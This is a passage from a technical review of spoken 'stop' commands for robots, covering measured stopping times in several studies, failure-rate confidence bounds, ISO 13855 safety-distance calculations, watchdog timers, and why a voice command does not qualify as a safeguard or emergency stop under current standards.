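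*VITA-E* (2025) uses two copies of its model, one to listen and one to control the robot. When the listening copy recognises a request to stop, it interrupts the other copy, and the software sends a halt command directly to the robot. A large model still has to process the request, but the stop does not depend on the copy carrying out the task. The system also has to distinguish a stop request from a change of task. If it mistook "stop" for a new task, the arm would move back to its starting position by reversing its earlier movements.

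## How fast and how reliably have complete systems stopped when told to?

Adding up separately measured delays can miss problems that appear only when the parts work together. For example, a program may recognise "stop" but reject it because of what the robot is doing. Tests of complete systems include such problems, but few exist, and some record only whether the robot stopped, not how long it took.

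### A spoken stop timed from cue to standstill

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test, in *OpenZilo*. Ten members of their laboratory, aged 20 to 35, used a ring containing two microphones and a motion sensor to control a Unitree Go2-W, a four-legged robot on wheels. The ring sent their Mandarin commands by Bluetooth to a computer, where the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed them and a program matched the transcript to a short list of commands. Participants could also stop the robot by briefly moving the hand upward.

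In the main experiment, a spoken instruction started the robot on a slow drive forwards. The participant then received four cues to turn the robot and a final cue to stop it. The group completed 50 drives with speech and 50 with gestures. The measured time ran from the stop cue until the robot was verifiably stationary, so it included the participant's reaction, the command, the software processing and the braking.

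Another experiment timed stops from the end of the word or gesture. It counted a stop only if the command had caused it, not if the robot had finished its routine or the experimenter had stepped in. Both experiments include some of the same stops, so their results are not independent.

| Command | Clock starts at | Successful stops | Median time | Middle half of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | cue | 47 of 50 | 2.18 s | 1.85–2.61 s |
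| Gesture | cue | 48 of 50 | 1.24 s | 1.01–1.52 s |
| Speech | end of word | 48 of 50 | 1.32 s | 1.09–1.59 s |
| Gesture | end of gesture | 46 of 50 | 0.49 s | 0.36–0.65 s |

Measured from the cue, gestures were 0.94 s faster than speech, mostly because the software recognised them faster. Participants took about 0.86 s to react and say the word (2.18 − 1.32) and about 0.75 s to react and move their hand (1.24 − 0.49), a difference of only 0.11 s. The other 0.83 s arose after they had finished. The pattern is clear enough even though medians do not subtract exactly.

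A quarter of the successful spoken stops took longer than 2.61 s, and Ding and colleagues give no maximum. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits reaction times and agrees well with these quartiles, one successful stop in twenty took longer than about 3.3 s. This estimate excludes the three failures among the 50 cues. Because 6% of the cues failed, there is no time within which 95% of all cues led to a successful stop.

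In the experiment that timed stops from the end of the spoken word, the software recognised 49 of the 50 spoken stops, but the robot stopped correctly only 48 times. Across all five spoken commands, 11 correctly recognised commands did not have the intended result. The causes of these failures are unknown. The software checks the state of the task before it passes on a command, so it may have rejected some of them, but a lost message or a fault in the robot could have had the same effect. One attempted stop gesture made the robot do something unintended, but no spoken stop did this.

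### Other measured times

Two robot arms have produced similar times, though with less detail about the tests. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) reports that a Doosan M0609 arm took an average of 1.2 s to respond to the Korean word for "stop", including deceleration. The system recognised the word every time, but the paper does not give the number of trials. The work was a training-course project, and its figures need some interpretation. For example, the paper states that all emergency stops execute within 100 ms, which can only apply once the software has recognised the word.

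Part of the 1.2 s probably comes from the way the system records speech. It sends audio to Whisper in one-second pieces, so after a word is spoken, the system waits half a second on average for the piece to end. A word that falls across the boundary between two pieces may not be complete in either.

The UR3e arm that Sangchai and colleagues programmed to halt on the word "STOP" had an average stop latency of 1.41 s (±0.14 s). They measured this while the arm was moving, but do not say when timing started and ended or how many trials they ran. If the timing ran from the end of the word to standstill, the result is close to the wheeled robot's 1.32 s. An ordinary step through the arm's planning software took about 7 s, so letting the stop command bypass the planner made the response much faster.

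An older system, described in *Co-speech Gestures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ekrekli, Angleraud and colleagues, 2023), took longer just to recognise speech. It let people halt a Franka arm by voice or by raising a wrist into a marked area of the camera image. Over 50 trials with various commands, an average of 1.9 s passed between a spoken command and its recognition, including a deliberate half-second delay to allow for natural pauses in speech. The arm's braking time would add to this.

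*VITA-E* reports that its humanoid robot took an average of 2.26 s to start answering aloud in ten tests. This delay is not the robot's stopping time. The model outputs the halt command first, before the words of the spoken reply, so the robot could begin braking before it speaks. Its stopping time could be shorter or longer than 2.26 s, depending on how long it takes to brake.

### A stop request during an approach

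*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a robot began another movement after being told to stop. A user had asked a Unitree G1 humanoid to find a person in black and wave to him. The robot had moved forward three times, by 0.5 m each time, when the man said "Stop approaching me!" While one model was still processing his words, the planning model continued the original task and sent the robot another 0.3 m towards him, in a movement that began 1.46 s after his request. The stop then took effect, and the robot neither walked further nor waved.

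Chen and colleagues do not give the time to standstill, but it must have been longer than 1.46 s. The stop was delayed because the listening model first had to turn the man's sentence into a new goal, "stop moving", and the planning model then had to turn that goal into a stop command. The robot's control software can interrupt a movement at once, so connecting a keyword spotter directly to it would have avoided both steps. Even a rule against starting new movements while someone is speaking would have prevented the extra 0.3 m.

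The team also ran repeated trials in which all commands were spoken. The robot halted and returned to a stable stance in 9 of 10 trials. It succeeded in only 6 of 10 when a spoken correction during movement required it to change its plan rather than just stop. The team attributes failures across its tests partly to the robot's own microphone, which did not always pick up what people said, and partly to models that did not keep track of what the robot had already done.

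### How much a small test can prove

*VITA-E* reports that its Fourier GR2 humanoid made an emergency stop in all 30 trials. Before training, the model never responded correctly to an emergency stop, so the researchers inserted requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements and trained the model to answer with a special halt command. The robot switched to a new task in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model treated the new instruction as conversation and only replied to it.

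Thirty successes do not show that the robot always stops. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The same method gives an upper limit for tests with some failures. The table shows the limits for the main results.

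| Robot and test | Successes | Observed failure rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier GR2, emergency stop | 30 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Go2-W, gesture after a cue | 48 of 50 | 4% | 12.1% |
| Go2-W, speech after a cue | 47 of 50 | 6% | 14.8% |
| Unitree G1, halt and stable stance | 9 of 10 | 10% | 39% |
| UR3e, recognition of "Stop" | 3 of 3 | 0% | 63% |

The last row comes from Sangchai and colleagues, who tested speech recognition with three participants and found no errors for "Stop". Their scores seem to count correctly recognised words, since a twelve-word sentence is scored out of 12. Each participant scored 1 out of 1 for "Stop", which suggests that each said it once.

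The table also shows that the tests cannot rank the systems. The upper limit on the Fourier robot's failure rate is higher than the rate observed for the Go2-W with speech, and the results for speech and gestures on the Go2-W differ by only one trial. The limits also assume that trials are independent, which is doubtful when the same people repeat them. For example, one participant with unclear pronunciation could have caused all three failures with speech.

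Small failure rates add up when people use a stop often. If a stop works on 94% of attempts, someone who needs it eleven times has about an even chance of at least one failure.

To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence, a robot would have to stop 299 times without a failure, and standards require safety functions to fail far less often than that. Tests of this size are common when a machine can run them. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot with a radio emergency stop. The researchers switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five situations, including through a closed glass door and through a building wall. A thousand trials without a failure would lower that limit from 1% to 0.3%. Researchers could test a spoken stop similarly by playing recordings of many different people through a loudspeaker. This would test everything except the time people take to notice a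 danger and speak.

The tests define success differently, which matters as well as the number of trials. Ding and colleagues required a verified standstill, but a test of speech recognition counts a correctly recognized stop command as a success even if the robot keeps moving. In *DeRail*, for example, the simulated arm often kept moving even though the instruction "remain still" had reached the model correctly.

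### Conditions missing from the tests

Separate tests of speech recognition have included some of the difficulties of real emergencies. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a non-native English speaker gave commands in quiet surroundings and with background noise like a busy restaurant's. The system recognised "stop robot" and "stop execution" ten times out of ten in both conditions, but "open tool" only seven times out of ten in the noise. Stop phrases may be relatively easy to recognise, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

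Speech recognition also gets worse with distance from the microphone. Oh and colleagues' system recognised the Korean word for "start" more than 95% of the time from up to 1.5 m away, but only 87% of the time from 2 m. A person who stands further from the robot has more time to stop it, but a microphone on the robot picks up their voice less well. Ding and colleagues' ring avoids this problem because the speaker wears the microphone, but a bystander without a ring cannot stop the robot.

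Accents have been studied less. Ekrekli and colleagues found that some non-native English speakers had to speak more clearly before the system recognised them, which is difficult to do in a moment of danger. None of these tests included shouting or several people calling out at once. Shouting changes how a word sounds, which may be a problem for Oh and colleagues' system because it rejects any command recognised with a confidence of 0.9 or less. A high threshold makes sense for "start" but not for "stop". Ding and colleagues did not measure how often their system stops the robot by mistake during ordinary conversation.

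The largest omission is surprise, because participants in the ring experiment knew that a stop cue was coming and responded to it, not to a dangerous movement. When people had to notice a robot's mistakes themselves, as in the test by Krüger and colleagues, their times varied far more. When the robot with ordinary eyes made early mistakes, times ranged from 2.45 to 12.73 s, and the standard deviation of 2.77 s is longer than the median stopping time with the ring. In practice, the time taken to notice a danger may vary more between people than response time varies between systems.

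### The measured total and the separate intervals

The ring experiments can be used to check the estimates for the five intervals. The left column below uses the earlier working values for a person who responds to a cue, a program that searches a final transcript for "stop", and a small robot arm. The right column comes from the ring experiments.

| Intervals | Sum of separate estimates | Ring experiments |
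|---|---|---|
| Noticing and word time, t_h + t_w | 0.95 s | about 0.86 s |
| Software time, t_s | 0.6–0.8 s | at least 0.83 s |
| Controller and braking time, t_r + t_b | 0.5 s | at most 0.49 s |
| Full stopping time | 2.05–2.25 s | 2.18 s |

The experiments did not measure the software and braking times separately, so both are given as limits. A stop by gesture took 0.49 s from the end of the gesture, including recognition, so the controller and brakes took at most that long. If they took the same time after a spoken stop, the speech software took at least 1.32 − 0.49 = 0.83 s.

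The totals agree closely, but partly by luck, because the estimate for the person is slightly too long and the one for the software is slightly too short. The robot was also a slow wheeled machine, not an arm. The times for the two arms give some further support. From the end of the word, the estimates add up to between 1.1 and 1.3 s, compared with reported times of 1.2 s for the Doosan arm and 1.41 s for the UR3e.

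The agreement makes it reasonable to estimate stopping times for designs that nobody has tested as a whole. With a keyword spotter, which needs about 0.2 s, the wheeled robot's median stopping time would fall from 2.18 s to about 1.5 s. With a cloud language model, it would rise to between 3 and 8 s, based on software times derived from Bajrami and colleagues. Nobody seems to have timed a cloud-model stop on a real robot through to standstill.

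These estimates still assume that the person is waiting for a cue and responds to it in about 0.4 s. If noticing an unexpected mistake takes about 2 s instead, the full stopping time with the ring rises to about 3.8 s. A keyword spotter would reduce this to roughly 3.1 s, most of which would be the time the person needs to notice the mistake and say the word.

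## How far away must a person stay for a spoken stop to protect them?

With the fastest kind of spoken stop, a person walking towards a machine has to be at least about 2.6 m away when the machine starts to do something dangerous. If the command has to pass through a slow cloud language model, the distance grows to about 24 m, which is more than most workshops have. Both figures use the formula engineers use for a light curtain, approach speed multiplied by stopping time (T), with the full stopping time of the spoken stop as T.

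### The times in the calculation

Four of the five intervals do not depend on the software.

| Interval | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing time t_h | 0.53 s | average time people took to stop an arm that moved the wrong way |
| Word time t_w | 0.40 s | assumption for a short, sharp "stop" |
| Controller time t_r | 0.10 s | measurement on a KUKA arm |
| Braking time t_b | 0.43 s | the same arm, slowing down from 1 m/s |

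The first value is from Sugimoto's experiment, which Helander and colleagues describe, and the last two are from *Safe physical HRI*. The four values add up to 1.46 s. The difference between the designs comes from the software time.

| Design | Software time t_s | Full stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotter | 0.14 s | 1.60 s |
| Local language model, median | 1.76 s | 3.22 s |
| Cloud language model, median | 4.9 s | 6.36 s |
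| Cloud language model, 95th percentile | 13.5 s | 14.96 s |

The keyword spotter's 0.14 s is the longest wireless command time that Gupta and colleagues filmed. Each of the other three values is a 0.5 s wait for silence plus a response time from Bajrami and colleagues: the median of 1.26 s for qwen3:8b on a local graphics card, and the median of 4.4 s and 95th percentile of 13.0 s for GPT-4o-mini in the cloud.

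The values for the person are optimistic because they describe someone who is watching the robot and expects it to go wrong. Words read aloud took about 0.5 s, not 0.40 s, and a keyword spotter probably needs closer to 0.2 s than 0.14 s. Correcting these two values would add 0.16 s, or 0.26 m at walking speed. The language model times, however, may overestimate the delay before a stop, because they include the model's whole response and the model can send the stop call before it finishes responding.

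### Three ways to close the gap

The distance also depends on who is moving. If a person walks towards a hazard that stays in one place, the distance is

1.6 × (t_h + t_w + t_s + t_r + t_b).

If a robot moves at speed v towards a person who stands still, it is

v × (t_h + t_w + t_s + t_r) + v × t_b/2.

The last term contains a half because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its original speed. If the person and the robot move towards each other, the distances they travel are added together. The following table uses a robot speed of 1 m/s.

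| Design | Person walks, hazard stays in place | Robot approaches, person stands still | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotter | 2.56 m | 1.39 m | 3.95 m |
| Local language model, median | 5.15 m | 3.01 m | 8.16 m |
| Cloud language model, median | 10.18 m | 6.15 m | 16.32 m |
| Cloud language model, 95th percentile | 23.94 m | 14.75 m | 38.68 m |

All of these distances exceed 0.5 m, so walking speed is the right value for K, not the higher speed for hands.

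In the local language model case where the robot and the person both move, the safety distance must cover both movements. The robot continues at 1 m/s for the first four intervals and then brakes at 1/0.43 = 2.33 m/s². The person walks at 1.6 m/s throughout.

| At the end of | Time since the danger began | Robot has moved | Person has moved | Gap has shrunk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | 0.53 s | 0.53 m | 0.85 m | 1.38 m |
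| Word time | 0.93 s | 0.93 m | 1.49 m | 2.42 m |
| Software time | 2.69 s | 2.69 m | 4.30 m | 6.99 m |
| Controller time | 2.79 s | 2.79 m | 4.46 m | 7.25 m |
| Braking time | 3.22 s | 3.01 m | 5.15 m | 8.16 m |

By the time the speaker finishes the word, the gap has shrunk by 2.42 m. The robot would reach a walking person who started any closer than that, even if the software and brakes acted instantly. The software adds another 4.58 m, more than half of the total, and the brakes add less than a metre.

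Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation for sensor-triggered stops in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. They conclude that a model's response time is a safety parameter in a robot, whereas in on-screen software it mainly affects service quality.

The KUKA arm needs much less space when a camera triggers the stop. *Safe physical HRI* gives a distance of 1.17 m when both the person and the arm are moving. This figure already assumes the arm moves at full speed during the reaction time, so it does not need the increase to 1.27 m suggested earlier. With a keyword spotter, the same arm needs 3.95 m. Of the extra 2.78 m, 1.38 m comes from noticing the danger, 1.04 m from saying the word and 0.36 m from the software. The comparison slightly favours the camera because the 1.17 m leaves out image-processing time.

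Many robots work in spaces smaller than these distances. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* has a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m. With a local language model, a person standing still in front of a robot moving at 1 m/s would need to be 3.01 m away, slightly more than the length of that cell. Bajrami and colleagues confine their humanoid to an area of 10 m by 10 m. The longest distance within that area is its diagonal of 14.1 m, less than the 16.32 m needed for a typical response from the cloud model when both the person and the robot are moving.

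### Who keeps walking?

Someone who shouts "stop" has seen the danger and will usually stop walking too. If the hazard stays in one place, stopping is enough to keep the speaker safe. A person who walks on for 0.53 s before noticing the danger covers 0.85 m and then stands outside the hazard zone, however long the software takes to respond.

The first column of distances therefore matters mainly for people other than the speaker. For example, a colleague may be walking backwards with a trolley when somebody else sees the danger and shouts. The colleague may hear the shout and stop, in which case the software isn't needed. But a colleague wearing ear protection, or a small child, may keep walking.

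A speaker who stops walking is still in the path of an approaching robot. Adding the 0.85 m from the noticing time to the robot's own travel gives 2.23 m for the keyword spotter, 3.85 m for the local model, and 6.99 m and 15.59 m for the cloud model. These are probably the most realistic figures for a person alone with a mobile robot. Stepping back would reduce them, unless a wall or table is behind the person.

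The figures for a person who stands still apply to people who were not already walking, such as someone working at a bench. They also apply to the wheelchair users for whom Xiao and Cossovich built their arm, who often cannot move aside. The last column is safer for a shared workshop or a home, because the person at risk may not be the speaker.

Even that column assumes an ordinary walking speed. DGUV describes an experiment in which a tracking system recorded the movements of twenty people doing assembly work beside a virtual robot. The results confirmed 1.6 m/s as a suitable value. They have little bearing on a running child, whom ISO 13855 does not cover. At twice walking speed, a child would need 5.12 m even with the keyword spotter and a hazard that stays in place.

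### How fast may the robot move?

In many rooms the distance is fixed and the designer can only change the robot's speed. Helander and colleagues put the condition in terms of time: a person has to complete the response before the robot has crossed the gap. For a person who stands still at distance S, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = S / (t_h + t_w + t_s + t_r + t_b/2).

| Design | 0.2 m to spare | 0.5 m to spare | 1 m to spare | 2 m to spare |
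|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotter | 0.14 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 0.72 m/s | over 1 m/s |
| Local language model, median | 0.07 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Cloud language model, median | 0.03 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Cloud language model, 95th percentile | 0.01 m/s | 0.03 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The formula uses a braking time of 0.43 s at every speed, although a slower arm stops sooner. With a constant deceleration of 2.33 m/s² instead, the speed limits for a distance of 1 m rise only to 0.75, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.07 m/s. The change is small because the robot covers most of the distance before it starts to brake.

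The Japanese researchers assumed that a technician's face would be at least 0.2 m from the arm. At that distance, the permitted speed with a keyword spotter is 14 cm/s, which happens to equal the Japanese limit. This does not make the limit safe for a spoken stop, because the Japanese figure allows for a slow reaction of 1.42 s, while the table uses the average of 0.53 s. With the slow reaction, the permitted speed falls to 9 cm/s for the keyword spotter and 5 cm/s for the local model.

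Slowing the robot down may not help if the person is walking towards it. A walking person covers 1 m in 0.63 s, before anyone has finished saying "stop". With the keyword spotter, the person covers 1.87 m before the brakes begin to act, so no robot speed is permitted at any shorter distance. The corresponding distances are 4.46 m for the local model and 9.49 m for the cloud model at its median delay.

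Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands parts to workers at a station where only 1.5 m is available. With a sensor-triggered stop that reacts in 0.2 s, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.9 m, including 0.33 m for reach and measurement errors. The designers could solve this by slowing the robot to about 0.7 m/s, improving its brakes or adding a barrier. If the stop depended on a spoken word, the only one of these measures that would be enough is a barrier that kept people from walking into the gap.

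### Slower people and measured stops

A reaction time of 1.42 s instead of 0.53 s adds 0.89 s to the full stopping time. This increases the required safety distance by 1.42 m for a person walking towards a fixed hazard, by 0.89 m for a robot approaching a person who stands still, and by 2.31 m if both move.

Even 1.42 s is short for a mistake that is hard to recognise. In the experiment by Krüger and colleagues, people took an estimated 2 s on average to say "stop" after a robot visibly made a mistake, and the slowest took at least 5.5 s. The next table shows what these delays mean for a person walking towards a stationary hazard.

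| Noticing time | Keyword spotter | Local language model, median | Cloud language model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 s | 2.56 m | 5.15 m | 10.18 m |
| 1.42 s | 3.98 m | 6.58 m | 11.60 m |
| 2.0 s | 4.91 m | 7.50 m | 12.53 m |
| 5.5 s | 10.51 m | 13.10 m | 18.13 m |

Replacing the cloud model with a keyword spotter shortens the required distance by 7.6 m in every row. But a very slow person with the keyword spotter still needs slightly more distance than an attentive person with the cloud model, because better software doesn't reduce the distance required by the person's own delay.

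The ring experiments by Ding and colleagues tested a complete system, so they provide a check on the calculated distances. At walking speed, a person covers 3.49 m in the median time of 2.18 s with speech, and 1.98 m in the median time of 1.24 s with gestures. The speech distance falls between those calculated for the keyword spotter and the local language model, as expected for a program that searches a finished transcript for the word.

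A distance based on a median is too short for half of the successful stops. Three of the 50 spoken stops failed, and no distance would have been enough for those, so the median-based distance of 3.49 m would have been enough in only about 24 of the 50 cases. Three quarters of the successful stops took no more than 2.61 s, and the corresponding distance of 4.18 m would have been enough in about 35 cases. With gestures, 2.43 m would have been enough in about 36 of 50 cases.

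Telling the robot to turn away instead would not have been faster. It began turning in response to speech a median of 2.32 s after the cue to turn, and it carried out 90.5% of turns correctly, compared with 94% of stops.

### What the distances leave out

The distances so far treat the person as a point. A microphone does not detect an outstretched arm, so a spoken stop needs the full reaching distance of 850 mm. Adding this and another 50 mm for errors in the person's position increases the keyword spotter's distance from 2.56 m to 3.46 m. Measured from the base of the KUKA arm, the distance is 4.26 m, which includes the arm's reach of 0.8 m.

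Camera systems need similar allowances. The camera in *Safe physical HRI* tracks points such as the nose and the wrists, so the researchers add 0.11 to 0.21 m for the parts of the body and the robot that extend beyond them. Such additions hardly matter for the slow designs, since an extra 0.9 m is only 4% of the longest distance for a fixed hazard, compared with about a third of the keyword spotter's distance.

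The calculation also assumes that the robot does not speed up before it brakes. That assumption is safe for the KUKA arm, whose top speed in that study is 1 m/s, but not for a mobile robot that is still accelerating.

A more basic problem is that ISO measures the separation distance from the detection zone, and a spoken stop has none. A light curtain's detection zone is in a fixed place, so an engineer can check the distance with a tape measure. A microphone picks up shouts from many places and gives no reliable information about where the person at risk is.

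The 2.56 m can therefore serve only as a rule that people must stay that far away whenever the robot is moving, not as a distance for installing a device. A line on the floor would only partly help them follow it. In the experiment that DGUV describes, people were poor at using a floor marking to judge where an invisible detection zone was at arm height. They entered the detection zone less often when there was a warning zone in front of it. Individuals also differed widely, and some accepted entering the detection zone if doing so did not slow down their work.

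The safety distance can also be too far for the microphone to pick up commands reliably. Oh and colleagues' robot already missed more commands from 2 m away, and a person at 2.56 m is even further from the microphone. At 24 m, a microphone on the robot might not pick up the shout at all.

### Why ten measurements are too few

The rule in ISO 13855 of using the highest of ten measurements works for brakes, whose slowest stops are only slightly slower than the rest. For GPT-4o-mini, however, the difference between the median and the 95th percentile is 8.6 s, which corresponds to 13.8 m at walking speed. The chance that ten independent measurements include none of the slowest 5% is

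0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An engineer who followed the rule exactly would, in six out of ten attempts, get a distance that is too short for at least one stop in twenty. Accounting for rarer delays requires many more measurements.

| Share of slow responses | Chance that ten measurements miss all of them | Measurements needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
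| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

One slow response does not show how slow others can be. As a rough estimate, suppose GPT-4o-mini's response times follow a log-normal distribution with the measured median and 95th percentile. One response in a hundred would then take longer than about 20 s, and one in a thousand longer than about 34 s. Adding the other intervals would give distances of 36 m and 57 m for a fixed hazard. The real distribution may be quite different, but the example shows that a stricter requirement can double the distance even if the robot stays the same.

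The numbers in the table also assume that the measurements are independent. Slow responses from a cloud service probably come in groups, for example when many customers use it at the same time. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent measurements that a set of grouped ones is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the total number of measurements, m is the number in each session, and ρ is the correlation between measurements in the same session. With their illustrative correlation of 0.1, ten measurements in one session provide about as much information as five independent ones. The chance that none of the ten falls in the slowest 5% then rises from 60% to about 76%. In their own example, 300 trials in 15 sessions are equivalent to about 103 independent trials.

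Spreading the measurements over different days and times is therefore better than taking many in a row. Even then, they describe only the service as it was during the tests, and the provider can later change the model or the number of servers. A brake, by contrast, changes slowly, and an engineer can inspect it.

### A timer that stops the robot by itself

The safe distance is the person's approach speed multiplied by the maximum time the robot can take to stop. If the software's response time has no upper limit, no finite distance is enough, and more measurements will not change that. For example, a program that hangs while waiting for a reply may never send the stop signal.

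Some limits are too loose to be useful. In the software of Bajrami and colleagues, the pauses between attempts could last ten minutes when a cloud service keeps refusing requests, and a person can walk 960 m in that time. The researchers also limited each response to 20 tool calls to prevent endless calling. This limit took effect in 21 responses, but it does not restrict how long the calls take. If each call took 1 s, the limit would take effect after 20 s, during which a person can walk 32 m.

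Yang and colleagues point out that software may still respond too late even if its 99th percentile response time is below the required time. If safety depends on a deadline, designers have to prove a worst-case response time or provide an independent fallback that acts soon enough. They can hardly prove a worst case for a cloud service that someone else runs. The fallback can be a simple timer on the robot that triggers a stop unless something resets it.

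If the timer starts when a person finishes speaking, its deadline replaces t_s in the calculation.

| Deadline after the end of the word | Full stopping time | Person walks, hazard stays in place | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.96 s | 3.14 m | 4.88 m |
| 1 s | 2.46 s | 3.94 m | 6.18 m |
| 2 s | 3.46 s | 5.54 m | 8.78 m |

A 2 s deadline reduces the longest distance for a fixed hazard from 24 m or more to 5.54 m. A shorter deadline reduces the distance further but causes more unnecessary stops. At 0.5 s, none of the language models that Bajrami and colleagues tested would normally respond in time, so the robot would stop after almost every sentence.

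Another version needs a regular message to keep the robot moving. The rescue robot in *Athena* cuts its power if its emergency stop receives no message for 300 ms. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* also stops if its safety connection fails. It took at most 1.3 s to stop, or 2.1 m at walking speed, when the researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected the antenna or the wired link, or stopped the safety controller. Keeping the robot within range of a single access point allowed a shorter time limit, and therefore a shorter distance, because the connection never had to switch to another.

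Such a timer is useful for a spoken stop only if the message comes from the keyword spotter, the program that listens for the word. If another program sends it, the robot will keep moving after the keyword spotter has crashed. The keyword spotter could send a message each time it finishes processing a short piece of audio. With a limit of 300 ms, a crash just as somebody says "stop" would delay the signal by no more than 0.3 s. The full stopping time would then be 1.76 s and the distance for a fixed hazard 2.82 m, only 0.26 m more than when the keyword spotter works normally.

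This timer does not help if the keyword spotter is running but fails to recognise the word. If shouting again takes 2 s, the distance grows by another 3.2 m, and the second attempt may fail too.

A robot can limit even this risk if its permission to move expires. Suppose that each permission lasts 1 s and the robot moves at 1 m/s. Without a new permission, it travels at most 1.22 m, including 0.22 m for braking, whether or not anyone hears the shout. The permissions cannot come from a cloud language model, which typically takes more than 4 s to respond. They could come from a sensor that checks whether the path is clear, or a person who holds down a button for as long as the robot should move.

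## Can a spoken stop count as a safeguard?

Under the current standards, a spoken stop cannot be the safeguard that protects people from a moving robot, and it cannot replace the emergency stop button. A manufacturer may still add a spoken stop as an extra way to halt the robot. The calculated distances show how much protection a spoken stop can give, but keeping to them does not make a microphone an approved protective device.

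### The safeguards in ISO 13855

ISO lists the safeguards covered by its distance rules: light curtains, laser scanners, safety cameras, pressure-sensitive mats and floors, two-hand controls, controls for a single hand or foot, and guards that stop the machine when someone opens them. Voice is not on the list, but the list begins with "include", so the omission alone does not rule voice out.

A bigger obstacle is that the standard's method requires planners to establish that a safeguard is suitable for the hazard before they calculate any distance. The safeguard has to detect a person's access to the hazard zone in time, and a microphone listening for a spoken word doesn't detect access. Anyone who puts the response time of a spoken stop straight into the formula has skipped the suitability check.

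ISO also excludes safeguards that a person can move closer to the hazard without tools, such as a two-hand control on a cable. A calculated distance is useless if the device can move. A spoken stop has the same weakness, because a person can walk right up to the robot and still say "stop". The standard also excludes running and people under 14, which makes it even less suitable for a robot in a family home.

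With the single-hand control on the list, the machine moves only while the person operates the control, so it stops if they faint or let go in fright. A robot that relies on a spoken stop, however, keeps moving if the person is silent.

### Why a shout is not an emergency stop

Like an emergency stop, a spoken stop depends on a person to trigger it, but ISO defines an emergency stop device as a manually actuated control. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), safety specialists answering a reader's question list the accepted forms, all of them mechanical: palm buttons, pull ropes, uncovered foot pedals, rods, and bars pushed with the body.

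Contributors from the sensor manufacturer Sick say that a touchscreen is not allowed as an emergency stop. An emergency stop needs "direct opening action", meaning that pressing the button physically forces the electrical contact apart. A touchscreen has no such contact, and it stops working if it loses power or someone reprograms it. The same objections apply to a microphone used for spoken stops.

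An emergency stop must also be available at all times, and regulators interpret this strictly. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) does not accept the flap stop as an emergency stop. A flap stop is a hinged yellow flap with a red button that covers the start and stop switches on small machines such as bench drills. The flap can stay open, so the button may not be available when someone needs it.

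Several voice systems would fail this test more clearly. The Pepper robot's software mutes the microphone while the robot is talking. Sangchai and colleagues send their audio to the transcription service AssemblyAI, so their spoken stop depends on a service outside the robot. A keyword spotter on the robot avoids both problems, but it does not help a person who is out of breath or cannot speak.

After an emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device by hand, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The arm that Sangchai and colleagues programmed resumes moving when the user says "OKAY", so one common word both resets and restarts it. Someone who stops the arm and then tells a worried coworker "I'm okay" might set it moving again.

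In a room with several robots, it must also be clear which machines will stop. ISO requires each emergency stop device to cover the whole machine, or a clearly identifiable part or group of machines. A button can be fixed beside the machine it stops, but a shout may reach every microphone in the room or only some of them.

A spoken stop would not be a safeguard even if it met all these requirements. ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and does not allow it to replace safeguarding. The Sick contributors explain why by quoting the American standard ANSI B11.19: an emergency stop device "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". It depends on a person reacting to a danger that already exists.

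The third edition of the standard, ISO (2015), is still current. A periodic review began on 15 October 2025 and has reached the stage where ISO circulates a summary of the results.

### Failures per hour and missed words

Standards also specify how reliable a stop function has to be. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that prevent the safety function from working.

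| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | small, slow industrial robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | minimum for emergency stops |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | other industrial robots |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | |

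The figures in years are based on a machine that runs day and night. Control Design gives the minimum for emergency stops, and Hartmann and colleagues report the levels that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 sets for its two classes of industrial robot.

It is tempting to compare these rates with the 6% of spoken stops that failed in the ring experiment, but the units differ. One is a number of failures per hour, the other a share of attempts. To convert between them, one has to know how often people need the stop:

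missed stops per hour = p × r,

where p is the share of commands that fail and r is the number of times per hour that someone needs to stop the robot. If p is 0.06 and someone needs the stop once every 1,000 hours, the result is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for PL a. If someone needs it only once every 100,000 hours, the result is 6 × 10⁻⁷, in the range for PL d. The recogniser is no better in the second case. People just depend on it less often.

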